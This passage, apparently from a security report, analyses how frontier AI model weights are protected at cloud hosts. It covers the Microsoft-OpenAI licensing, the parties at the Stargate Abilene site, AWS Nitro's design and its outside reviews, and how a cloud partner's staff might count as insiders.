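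The latest terms date from April 2026, when Microsoft announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026) that its license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention research separately, so the October terms for research may still apply. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud company, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Every cloud that runs a model needs the weights on its machines, so the number of hosts to secure may grow.

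Two days later, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had a frontier model royalty-free until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Microsoft now also competes with OpenAI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch without using OpenAI's models.

### Protecting weights from a host that may hold them

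Microsoft's license doesn't prove that its engineers can open OpenAI's weights, because a host can run a model inside sealed hardware without any of its staff seeing the weights. But Microsoft's rights extend to the code for fine-tuning, and Nadella told investors that the company was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and cut costs. Some of that work may only change the software around the model. If Microsoft's engineers also modify the models themselves, some of them probably need fuller access than a sealed system would allow.

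If Microsoft may lawfully hold a model, OpenAI can't expect to keep the weights secret from Microsoft as a company. OpenAI can still try to keep them from Microsoft employees who don't need them and from outsiders who break into Microsoft, as state-backed hackers have done before. Its success depends on how well Microsoft protects its own copies. OpenAI can encrypt its files, hold the keys and approve the software on its own servers, but none of this protects a second copy that Microsoft runs under its own keys, so the weights are only as safe as the less secure copy.

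Lawful access also makes theft harder to recognize. A single attempt to open the weights is enough to raise the alarm if no host employee should ever open them, but when a product team opens them every day, security staff have to tell a spy's request from a colleague's. Microsoft can reduce this problem by keeping few copies, limiting them to a small team and recording each use. Its two most recent announcements about the partnership don't cover any of these measures, beyond a promise of "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI.

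Microsoft has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's model weights. It held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and it sells products that depend on the models. A leak would reduce the value of both. This incentive makes deliberate misuse by Microsoft less likely, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an attacker with a stolen login.

Technical barriers against the host are still useful for material that the license doesn't cover, and at hosts with no license. CoreWeave, for example, has no general right to see the models that OpenAI trains on its machines, so hardware that kept its staff out would enforce what the contract already requires. Barriers at Microsoft's sites can also prevent sabotage. A right to use a model doesn't include a right to alter OpenAI's own copy, and attestation could help OpenAI detect tampering with the software that loads and runs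 that copy.

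## Landlord, builder, operator and tenant at the Stargate sites

Microsoft fills most of the host's roles at its Fairwater sites, but several companies share those roles at Stargate, the group of data centers that OpenAI is developing with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. OpenAI therefore depends on the staff and systems of several hosts, and it may have no contract with some of those companies.

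The most advanced Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts for the computers and the computing power of about a million H100 GPUs. Epoch projected the date for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took. In September, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene, so the site has already held the weights of a frontier model.

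### The four main parties at Abilene

**Lancium** is the landlord. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), which recruits businesses to the city, described it as the owner and "master developer" of the campus. Lancium had built a 200-megawatt electrical substation, was adding a 1-gigawatt one, and leased part of the land to Crusoe. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a data center directory, confirms that Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026) lists funds run by the investment firm Blackstone as owners of Lancium, and Nvidia has since bought a stake.

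**Crusoe** built the eight buildings through a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Converge Digest. It also runs a gas-fired power plant on the site, so Lancium doesn't control all of the electricity. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, puts the first set of turbines at 360 megawatts. The whole site needs about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling.

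**Oracle** owns the chips and runs the computers. Crusoe (2025) announced that the first part of the campus was "up and running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure" and that Oracle had delivered the racks. Cleanview lists Crusoe as the site's operator, but this seems to refer to the buildings and the power supply. Oracle's role matters more than Crusoe's for the security of the model weights.

OpenAI is the tenant, although it gets the computers through Oracle. Under the first plan, according to Data Center Dynamics, Crusoe was going to lease the site to Oracle, which would lease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Even without Microsoft in the chain, OpenAI probably has to go through Oracle if it wants Crusoe to change a lock or move a camera.

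### What each party's staff can reach

Some of the entries below are inferences from each company's role.

| Party | Physical reach | Systems it administers | What an attacker gains by compromising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land and substations; probably not the computer halls | Grid connection and high-voltage equipment | A power cut, but no direct route to the weights |
| Crusoe | Buildings, cooling equipment and gas turbines; the halls during construction and perhaps afterward | Building controls and on-site power | An outage, or a chance to hide devices or bring people into the halls |
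| Oracle | Servers, storage and network equipment | The management plane, and possibly the operating systems | Control over how servers start, which can lead to theft, sabotage or an outage unless technical barriers stop it |
| OpenAI | Servers, when its staff work beside Oracle's | Its own software, models and user accounts | The most direct route to the weights, and the easiest way to alter a model |

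The table omits the investors behind Lancium and Crusoe because owning shares doesn't normally give anyone a badge or a login. They may receive construction plans and schedules, which would help a spy choose a target. Nvidia, one of these investors, also designs the chips, but its stake in Lancium adds little to the access it already has as a supplier.

Oracle's job ad *Data Center Technician/Lead* (2025) is for technicians in Abilene who can repair hardware, install operating systems and use iLO, one manufacturer's version of the BMC. The duties include patching servers and managing outside vendors. Much of the ad is generic, so it doesn't prove that Oracle's technicians administer the operating systems on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI rents bare metal, the technicians may have no login to those systems, but they would still handle the machines, on shifts that run day and night.

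Oracle makes these jobs conditional on a background check and requires staff to provide biometric data, such as a fingerprint, for access control. A background check may catch an applicant with a criminal record, but it can't predict whether someone will later take a bribe. Biometrics confirm who came through a door but don't show what that person did to a server.

OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician, AI Compute Infrastructure* (2025) advertises for a "primary on-site hardware contact" at Abilene, who plans repairs with Oracle and checks that the work meets OpenAI's needs. The ad states that this person will not direct the partner's staff. OpenAI also prefers applicants who can interpret alerts from BMCs, which suggests that it sees at least some hardware health data.

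Such a person could notice a repair that makes no sense, though the ad doesn't list security among the duties. It asks for five days a week on site, while Oracle's technicians cover all seven, day and night. One employee working 40 hours would be there for less than a quarter of the week. OpenAI may have other staff at Abilene.

OpenAI also sets security standards. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* describes a job designing cameras, door controls and intruder alarms with outside providers, for data centers run under several arrangements. Such standards bind Crusoe or its contractors only if the contracts between the companies include them.

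### Construction beside running computers

A weakness can easily go unnoticed when one company hands finished work to another, because each may assume the other has checked. Abilene has had many such handovers because OpenAI began using the site long before Crusoe finished it.

According to Epoch AI, the first building became fully operational on about September 26, 2025. Satellite images from that day show trucks and construction equipment still beside the second building. In March 2026, two buildings were complete and six were under construction, according to Fortune (2026). w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* quotes Crusoe thanking 7,000 tradespeople who came to the site every day. At least two buildings had not been delivered when Magouyrk spoke about GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI must have trained the model while construction continued on the campus.

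A fence between the finished and unfinished buildings, with separate gates and badges, would keep most builders out of the live halls. But the construction workforce is large and changes from week to week. Guards expect to see unfamiliar people with ladders, tools and boxes of cable, so they will find it hard to spot an intruder among them.

Interior work on a building can continue after the computers start to arrive. OpenAI reported that Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the interior work on the first building was not due to be finished until September. Workers fitting out rooms may therefore have been in the same building as new servers for weeks. Those servers probably held no valuable weights yet, but someone left alone with one for a few minutes could still have attached a device to it or changed its firmware.

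Opening a new building also extends the network. Crusoe planned for all eight buildings to share "a single integrated network fabric" so that the GPUs could work together. Each time Oracle connects a finished hall, it links cables that contractors recently installed to machines that may already hold model weights. A device hidden in the new hall would then have a path toward the old ones. The danger is smaller if OpenAI encrypts traffic between servers and requires attestation from every new machine before it joins. Inspecting the hall before connecting it also helps, as does canceling every badge and password the building crews used.

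The builders will stay in the area after the eighth building is running. Converge Digest reports that Crusoe has broken ground on a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next door. OpenAI considered expanding onto that land but decided against it. Lancium and Crusoe will therefore have staff with good reason to be near two rival labs' machines, and Microsoft will be next to a site where OpenAI chose a different cloud company.

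### Building controls and the power plant

Computers called building management and electrical power management systems control a data center's temperature, pumps and electricity. Crusoe advertised for an engineer to lead work on these systems from design and installation through maintenance, in a role not tied to a particular site. Another Crusoe ad, for an *Operations & Maintenance Technician III* at the Abilene power plant, lists opening and closing circuit breakers among the technician's tasks.

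An attacker in these systems can stop the cluster without accessing a server. Racks of modern accelerators run so hot that they need liquid cooling, and they have to slow down or shut off soon after it fails. Repeated sudden stops could also wear out equipment and set OpenAI's training back by days. The attacker could also use power readings to tell roughly when a large training run starts and ends.

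Attackers can reach the weights through these systems only if someone connects the systems' network to the servers' network for convenience, or if an engineer uses one laptop on both. Contractors who install controls often leave accounts for later maintenance, and these are easy to forget when the building changes hands. Cleanview names GE Vernova and Caterpillar's Solar Turbines as suppliers of the turbines. If either company has a remote connection for servicing its machines, Crusoe has to secure that too.

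Splitting the power supply between Lancium and Crusoe has the advantage that an attacker who shut down Lancium's substations would not automatically shut down Crusoe's turbines. However, the first 360 megawatts of turbines could supply less than a third of the site's full load, and only if the electrical controls disconnected the rest quickly enough. Cleanview thinks Crusoe may be adding enough turbines to power the whole campus.

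### Deliveries and repairs

Oracle handed over 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. That is about 1,400 GPUs a day, or about 20 racks if each rack holds 72, as in the Nvidia design that Oracle first installed there. Nobody can take apart that many machines to look for an added component, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

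In another ad for Abilene, Oracle says technicians put the racks in place, attach the cables, switch them on and hand them to a separate team that prepares them for use. Before they arrive, the racks pass through a factory and at least one freight company. Automatic checks at the final step can find altered firmware if the hardware reports it accurately, but they are less likely to find a small device on a cable.

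Repairs repeat the same problem on a smaller scale. A typical repair at Abilene might go as follows:

1. OpenAI's monitoring software finds a faulty server.
2. OpenAI's on-site contact passes the problem to Oracle.
3. An Oracle technician, or a vendor's specialist under Oracle's supervision, opens the server and replaces a part.
4. Oracle returns the server to OpenAI, and the old part goes to storage, to the manufacturer or to a shredder.

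A replacement part has its own firmware, so OpenAI has to check the repaired machine again, as if it were new, before sending it a key. The removed part may contain data. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a disk keeps its data, so encryption is the main protection for a removed disk. An attacker can also cause a fault to bring a technician to a particular server.

Oracle's technicians have to finish repairs within agreed times, so even honest ones have a reason to skip a slow check when many machines are waiting. OpenAI also wants fast repairs. Withholding keys from a repaired server until it passes attestation is more reliable than asking technicians to be careful.

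### How the roles change at other sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) compared the seven US sites in April 2026, when only Abilene was operating. The four sites below divide the work differently.

| Site | Developer of the buildings | Power | Planned owner of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, on Lancium's land | Lancium's grid connection and Crusoe's gas turbines | Oracle |
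| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Gas plant on site | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | Mostly new generation that SB Energy plans to build | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Probably the local grid | SoftBank |

At Shackelford County, the data center company Vantage seems to take on most of the work that Lancium and Crusoe divide at Abilene. OpenAI has fewer companies to watch there, and there is no handover between a landlord and a separate builder. Oracle has the same role as at Abilene, so it is still the host best placed to reach the model weights.

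Vantage is developing a second site, in Wisconsin. Oracle was due to own the hardware at five of the seven sites, including one in New Mexico that was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. An attacker who compromised Oracle's administrators might reach several Stargate sites at once, depending on how Oracle separates them. Magouyrk told investors that Oracle's ability to run "a large multi-tenant fleet" was an advantage. If the same systems manage that fleet and the Stargate sites, Abilene has the weakness described earlier for a dedicated cluster on a shared management plane.

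OpenAI has more say over security at the Milam County site. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a lease for the 1.2-gigawatt site and had chosen SB Energy to build and operate it, so OpenAI can put its security requirements directly into an agreement with SB Energy. The two companies also plan to combine OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's construction work, which could let OpenAI decide where the walls, doors and cable routes go before construction starts. OpenAI also partly owns SB Energy, because it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company.

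The simpler arrangement also gives one company more control. An attacker inside SB Energy could affect the building, its cooling and much of its electricity, while doing the same at Abilene would require attacking both Lancium and Crusoe. Plans from 2025 had SoftBank owning the hardware, but they predate OpenAI's announcement of the lease and may have changed. The announcement doesn't name the company that will administer the computers. If OpenAI administers them itself, attackers couldn't reach the weights through Oracle's staff, but OpenAI would have to do Oracle's work. It has begun hiring facilities managers for its campuses.

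Lordstown is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn make AI servers and data center equipment. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* reported that SoftBank had broken ground on a data center there, but Epoch AI's satellite image from February showed only some cleared land. The factory may matter more for security than the data center, because someone who altered servers on its production line could affect every site that receives them, including sites where SoftBank has no other role.

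Lancium and Crusoe are reusing the Abilene model at a new campus in Childress County, Texas. EnergyCapital reports that Lancium will own the land and manage the energy infrastructure, while Crusoe will design, build and operate the campus for an unnamed technology company. Experience at Abilene could make later handovers safer, but a flaw in Crusoe's standard building controls could recur at each new site.

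### Is a site only as secure as its weakest party?

People often say that a system with many parties is only as secure as the weakest of them. A simple calculation seems to support a still gloomier view, in which each additional company makes matters worse. Suppose each party has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and that these events are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* parties is compromised is then

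1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each party independently has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 7.8 percent with four parties and 14.9 percent with eight. With four parties over five years, it is about 33 percent. The 2 percent is only an illustration. A small contractor facing a capable state could be at far greater risk, and a large cloud company attracts many more attacks but has better defenses.

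These figures are not the chance that someone steals the weights. They count a break-in at Lancium's office the same as a break-in at OpenAI, although the first gives no direct route to a model. To estimate theft, one also needs the chance that compromising each party leads to the weights. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Party | Chance of compromise in a year | Chance that compromise leads to theft | Contribution to yearly risk |
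|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2% | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| Oracle | 2% | 1 in 4 | 0.5% |
| Crusoe | 2% | 1 in 50 | 0.04% |
| Lancium | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% |

The total chance of theft is about 1.5 percent, a fifth of the earlier figure. Adding four construction firms with the same 1-in-50 chance as Crusoe raises the chance of at least one compromise to 14.9 percent, but the chance of theft rises only to about 1.7 percent. If better technical barriers cut Oracle's figure from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20, the total for the original four parties falls to about 1.1 percent. Making Lancium perfectly secure would hardly change the total. OpenAI should therefore care more about what each party can reach than about how many parties there are.

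The assumption of independence is also wrong. An attacker who wants OpenAI's weights may go after all four companies in the same campaign. The companies may use the same security software or hire the same electrical contractor, and an email from a compromised partner is easier to trust than one from a stranger. In the extreme case where any successful attack compromises all four, the chance of at least one compromise is 2 percent instead of 7.8, but the attacker gets all four companies' access at once.

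This matters most for attacks that need two parties. Suppose a thief needs someone from Crusoe to open a hall and a stolen Oracle login to make a restart look routine. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.04 percent. If compromising Crusoe gives the attacker a one-in-four chance of getting into Oracle, the chance rises to at least 0.5 percent, more than ten times as high. Separate badges, accounts and networks for each company keep the risk closer to the lower figure.

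The saying about the weakest party applies better to outages than to theft. Any of the four parties could stop much of the cluster, and an attacker needs to succeed against only one, so 7.8 percent is a fairer guide to how often someone would be in a position to try. For theft, a weak party is a serious problem if it has a route to the weights or can help an attacker reach someone who does. At Abilene, that includes Oracle but not a subcontractor who paints the offices, unless the subcontractor's badge also opens the computer hall.

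## How AWS Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out, and what that means for Project Rainier

Amazon is as close to the lab's weights at Project Rainier as Oracle is at Abilene, but it says its staff cannot read what a customer runs on its servers. It bases this claim on the Nitro System, the custom hardware and software beneath all modern EC2 servers. If the claim is true, Amazon's technicians can maintain the machines that hold Claude's weights but cannot copy the weights. The dispute over whether a cloud partner's employees count as insiders under Anthropic's security commitments would then matter less.

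### How Nitro works

On a conventional virtualized server, the main processors run the customers' virtual machines alongside the provider's software for networking, storage and monitoring. Administrators log in to that software to maintain the machine, and an administrator with enough privileges can usually read the customers' memory. Amazon moved the provider's work onto separate hardware and removed the administrator login. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts.

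The Nitro Cards are small computers inside the server's case, each with its own processor and firmware. One of them, the Nitro Controller, is the only connection between the server and Amazon's management systems. Other cards link the server to its disks and network, and encrypt the data that passes through them. According to AWS, the encryption keys are unencrypted only in the cards' memory, where neither AWS staff nor programs on the main processors can read them.

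The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main circuit board and extends the Controller's checks to the rest of the server. When a server starts, the following happens:

1. The Controller measures its own firmware, piece by piece. If anything has changed, the data it needs to continue stays encrypted and the server goes out of service.
2. The security chip meanwhile holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so that neither can run any code.
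3. The Controller checks the firmware of the main board and the BMC.
4. If the firmware passes, the chip releases the processors and the BMC, and they start.

Once the server is running, the chip stops the main processors from rewriting firmware. This matters most on bare metal, where one tenant could otherwise leave malicious firmware for the next.

The Nitro Hypervisor divides the processors and memory among virtual machines and assigns accelerators to them. It has no shell (a prompt where an administrator types commands), no network connection of its own and no general file system. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that the hypervisor and the Controller communicate only in response to commands. Amazon treats any attempt by either to start communication as a sign of a bug or a break-in.

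Amazon's staff can work on a running server only through a fixed set of administrative commands. AWS states that this applies even to staff with the highest privileges, that it logs every command, and that none of the commands can reach customer data. The drawback is that engineers can't log in to examine a rare fault and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

Nitro would block much of the attack described earlier, in which an intruder uses an administrator's stolen login to restart a lab's server with altered software. On a Nitro server, the login would let the intruder stop the machine, but there should be no command for changing the software beneath the customer's virtual machine or reading its memory. This makes Rainier's use of EC2 less worrying, provided Nitro works as Amazon describes.

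### What Amazon promises in its contract

In the Nitro section of its public service terms, last updated in May 2026, AWS states that there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read, copy or modify a customer's content on a Nitro server or on an encrypted disk volume attached to one. It also promises to log all use of the administrative commands. In its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave promises not to look at the data, rather than stating, as Amazon does, that its staff are unable to.

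Amazon built the technical barrier and could change it, but the statement in its contract terms would then be false. Customers could hold Amazon to that statement, although a lawsuit would not get stolen weights back.

The Nitro section of Amazon's standard terms covers only EC2 servers and encrypted volumes of Elastic Block Store (EBS), Amazon's network-attached disks. It does not mention S3, Amazon's file storage service, where a lab might keep its checkpoints. EC2 customers also waive any right of physical access to Amazon's servers. Under these terms, Anthropic could not send someone to inspect a suspicious machine, whereas OpenAI's on-site contact at Abilene can inspect one. Anthropic may have negotiated better terms, since its own contract with Amazon is not public.

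### What is public about Rainier

Amazon says Project Rainier is built from UltraServers, each of which joins four physical servers with 16 Trainium2 chips apiece. Short-range links called NeuronLinks connect the 64 chips in an UltraServer. A second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers to one another, both within and between data centers.

The "nearly half a million" chips that Amazon announced would fill about 7,800 UltraServers of 64 chips each, or 31,000 physical servers. Amazon also wrote of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which would require well over half a million chips. Anthropic now uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, though not necessarily all at Rainier. It has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity on Trainium2 and its successors. Anthropic's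 reliance on Nitro will therefore probably grow.

The three states that Rainier covers are also public, but its software is less well documented. AWS reports that Anthropic uses Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, which can now handle up to 100,000 machines in one cluster. A single EKS cluster could manage all 31,000 servers estimated above. It is not public whether Rainier's servers run the Nitro Hypervisor or are bare metal, who controls the keys, or whether Anthropic requires attestation before a server receives the keys.

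### Following the weights through a Trainium server

The weights start as encrypted files. If they are on an encrypted EBS volume or on the server's own disks, a Nitro Card decrypts them automatically as they pass into the server, so this encryption mainly guards against disk theft. Customers can still create unencrypted EBS volumes. Anthropic can add its own encryption before storing the weights, and that protection then depends on which machines get the key.

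Amazon introduced a form of attestation for this in 2025. Amazon product managers Arvind and Yap (2025) explained how it works in their talk *Protecting Data in Use with Nitro Enclaves and EC2 Instance Attestation*. The customer builds a machine image, a complete copy of the software a server will start with, and adds its fingerprint to the rules for a key in Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS). A component called NitroTPM measures the software at startup, the Nitro System signs the result, and KMS checks it before releasing the key. Yap listed Trainium2 among the supported hardware.

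The weakness is that Amazon's hardware makes the measurement, Amazon's system signs it, and Amazon's key service (KMS) checks it. A customer that writes its own checking software can replace KMS with its own key store, but it can't replace the hardware or the signing system. The fingerprint Yap described covers the customer's image and startup process, so it would probably not reveal a change to the hypervisor or the cards.

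The server uses the key to decrypt the weights into its main memory. AWS encrypts that memory on recent processors, including its own Graviton line from the second generation onward. The processor automatically decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it, so the encryption mainly protects against someone who attacks the memory chips directly. Administrators cannot read the main memory because there is no command for doing so.

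Nitro therefore differs from confidential computing in the stricter sense used earlier, in which the hardware shuts out even the hypervisor. Nitro customers still have to trust the hypervisor. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, reached the same conclusion about Nitro Enclaves, which are sealed compartments inside an EC2 server. It said users must assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously". Amazon also offers some servers that use an AMD feature to encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, but its summary of this option doesn't mention Trainium.

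The weights then move from main memory to the Trainium chips. AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon's statement that no employee can access data customers send to an accelerator. The statement names Trainium, but it covers access, not encryption. AWS (2024) also announced plans to keep data encrypted from end to end on the "upcoming" Trainium2 and to let customers verify the software before loading anything into the chip. The 2025 attestation system delivered the verification, but Amazon's later descriptions of the system don't establish whether the weights are encrypted while they cross from the main processor to the accelerator. AWS's list of processors with encrypted memory doesn't include Trainium, although the decrypted weights spend most of their time in the accelerator's memory.

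Finally, the chips exchange partial results and, depending on how Anthropic divides the work, some of the weights. Under Amazon's principles for secure AI infrastructure, communication between accelerators "must be protected", and AWS wrote in 2024 that Trainium2 provides this protection. It did not specify how, or whether the protection covers the NeuronLink cables between servers. For the wider network, AWS states that recent Nitro Cards automatically encrypt all traffic between EC2 servers on a customer's private network. This probably includes EFA traffic, since EFA is part of EC2's networking, but AWS's description of the encryption doesn't mention EFA. This is worth confirming because Rainier's UltraServers use EFA even between buildings.

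Amazon's documentation is most precise about storage and the release of keys, and least precise about the accelerators. Anthropic may have seen more detailed documents under a confidentiality agreement.

### The NCC Group reviews

Amazon often cites an outside review as support for its claims. In late 2022 it hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish version of the report, set out seven claims by Amazon and assessed each one:

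- No employee can log in to the server beneath a customer's virtual machine.
- No administrative command can reach customer content there.
- No employee can read content on the server's own disks or on encrypted EBS volumes.
- No employee can read encrypted data that crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
- Amazon logs every use of those commands.
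- Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan interviewed several of Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents that Amazon kept on its own systems. They found that the design fully supported all seven claims. They also described safeguards that Amazon's public pages cover in less detail. An operator needs a digital token to use a command, and the token expires quickly and works only on certain machines. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. There is no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, and nobody can give a single server its own version of the software.

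The reviewers judged that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. This is reassuring for an ordinary cloud customer but somewhat less so for a lab, because an operator who stopped a few well-chosen servers each day could keep interrupting a large training run.

The review has large limits, most of which Redford and Kuan stated. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that what Amazon built matches the design it described. They did not evaluate the cards, the hypervisor, the firmware or physical security. They also left out EC2's wider control services, which decide what each server should run. An intruder in those services might start a lab's server with a different machine image. The lab's best protection would be a key policy that rejects that image's fingerprint.

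The review also predates Rainier's hardware. Redford and Kuan finished it in April 2023, and Amazon was still calling Trainium2 "upcoming" a year later. Accelerators do not appear in any of the seven claims. The review therefore supports the general design that Rainier inherits but provides no evidence about what happens to weights after they leave the main processor.

NCC Group has since reviewed EKS, which matters because someone who controlled Anthropic's EKS clusters could place a program next to the weights. Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, assessed eight claims over six weeks and confirmed all of them at the design level. They found that Amazon's staff can run only commands on an approved list, and that any change to the administrative tools needs more than one person's approval. Customers who switch on audit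 logs can also see what Amazon's staff do through their cluster's control interface. Amazon's public account of Nitro describes no similar way for customers to see Nitro's command logs.

This was another design review based on interviews and documents. Natesan and Leadbeater did not examine the code that enforces the approved list, and they considered only threats from Amazon's employees. They excluded automated accounts with access to EKS and the question of who holds their passwords. Such an account would be useful to a state attacker because it is already trusted and nobody expects a person to be using it.

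### Testing the claim that no operator can read the weights

Amazon's claim depends on several assumptions, which are not equally well supported.

Nitro protects whoever rents the server from the people who run it. At Rainier, that customer is Anthropic. But many companies use Claude through Bedrock, a service in which Amazon runs the models of several labs. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that these models run in an account that Bedrock owns and that model providers can't enter, so the "customer" that Nitro protects there is another part of Amazon. To address this, Amazon built Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock that gives operators no technical means of reading customer data. AWS's description focuses on the data that Bedrock's users send, so it is less clear how far the protection extends to a lab's weights. Even if Anthropic has excellent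 protection at Rainier, it may have to rely on different safeguards for its copies on Bedrock.

Nitro's protection against Amazon's staff depends on nobody misusing the power to sign software. Nitro servers run only software that Amazon has signed, and Amazon can replace the hypervisor while customers' programs continue to run. This lets Amazon fix flaws quickly, but a malicious update with a valid signature could give someone the access that Nitro is designed to prevent. Such an update would not require restarting the server and probably would not change the fingerprint that the customer checks.

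Redford and Kuan concluded that Amazon's release process would stop even a Nitro developer from slipping in unauthorized functions. Since no server can have its own special version, a malicious update aimed at Anthropic would have to go through the same process as any other, where more people could notice it. This is a strong defense against one dishonest engineer, but not against a decision by Amazon's leadership, which controls the process. There, Anthropic has to rely on the contract and on Amazon's interest in keeping its customers and protecting its large investment in Anthropic.

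**Staff do not collude.** Natesan and Leadbeater described the aim of EKS as a boundary that operators can't cross "unilaterally", which does not rule out several people acting together. If a change needs two approvals, a spy agency could recruit two people, or recruit one and steal the other's login. It could also recruit only the person who writes the change and disguise the malicious code as an innocent mistake, so that an honest reviewer approves it. Separate roles, quotas and constant monitoring of the logs make this harder. NCC Group did not estimate how many conspirators it would take to defeat Nitro.

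**Nitro's protection assumes that the software has no serious undiscovered flaw.** A single bug in the hypervisor could let an attacker read memory that no command exposes. Amazon keeps the hypervisor small, which leaves fewer places for bugs, and raises an alarm at any unexpected communication. It also uses mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new component that controls all access to the memory of virtual machines, so the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it and can't read customers' data directly.

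Amazon proved that the engine keeps each virtual machine's data private while the machine is created, run and shut down. The proof covers every possible sequence of these operations, whereas testing can check only some. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) puts the computer-checked proof at 330,000 lines. Saidi notes that it assumes the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes extending the work to the management of devices on the PCI connection, the type that links accelerators to a server.

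Amazon launched the engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor. Rainier was already running on Trainium2 when Amazon announced the engine, and Amazon has not listed those machines among the ones that use it. For now, the proof is better evidence of Amazon's plans for Nitro than of how well Nitro protects Claude's weights. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would be better evidence than interviews with its engineers.

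**No law forces Amazon to help.** Amazon's service terms allow it to remove or block a customer's content in response to a government order, but not to read it. If a court demanded the weights from a running Nitro server, Amazon could reply that it has no means of extracting them. It could still be told to hand over stored files, which would be of little use if Anthropic had encrypted them with its own key. An order to write and sign new software that extracts the data would be harder to answer. Amazon's descriptions of Nitro don't address such an order, and the technical barriers would not stop Amazon from obeying it. US authorities would have little reason to try this against Rainier, since they could serve an order on Anthropic directly.

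**Removing the login does not prevent physical attacks on the hardware.** A technician could still attach a probe to a memory chip or a cable. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guarded perimeters and strict control over who enters the buildings as the main defenses. The security chip also makes firmware harder to alter, and encryption helps protect the main processors' memory. NCC Group tested none of these protections, and Amazon documents no equivalent encryption for the Trainium chips' memory, which holds the weights while they are in use.

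## Whether a cloud partner's staff count as insiders

Even if Nitro works as Amazon describes, some people at Amazon, such as the engineers who sign Nitro's software, may still be able to access a lab's weights. Anthropic has publicly promised to protect its weights from some kinds of attackers but not others, and the exceptions include certain insiders. Whether the promise covers a cloud partner's staff therefore depends on who counts as an insider, which was publicly disputed in November 2025.

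### Three definitions

- **Employment:** an insider works for the lab, as an employee or perhaps as a contractor.
- **Authorized access:** an insider is anyone who has permission to enter a place, use a system or read data, whoever employs them.
- **Practical ability:** an insider is anyone who can reach the systems that hold the weights, with or without permission.

The definition based on authorized access does not specify what a person must be authorized to access. For example, a technician may have permission to open a server but not to read its memory. The table applies each definition to three people who work for a host.

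| Person at the host | Employment | Authorized access | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair technician | Outsider | Insider if permission to handle the server is enough; outsider if it takes permission to read the weights | Insider, unless technical barriers protect the running machine |
| Firmware engineer | Outsider | Same as the technician, though the permission is to change low-level software and the engineer may never visit the site | Insider if the engineer can get a malicious update released |
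| Data-center executive | Outsider | Probably an outsider, unless the job comes with a badge or a login to the machines | Insider in effect, because the people with badges and logins take the executive's orders |

The partner's executives are the hardest staff to classify. An executive may never touch a server but can tell guards to admit a visiting team, or tell a manager to move a customer's work to a different machine.

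A lab planning its defenses should care most about practical ability, since that is what an attacker needs. But practical ability is a poor way to define insiders in a written commitment. Anyone who succeeded in breaking in would count as an insider, so a commitment that excluded insiders would cover no successful attack. The commitment has to define insiders by employment or authorized access, and many of a host's staff are insiders under one definition but not the other.

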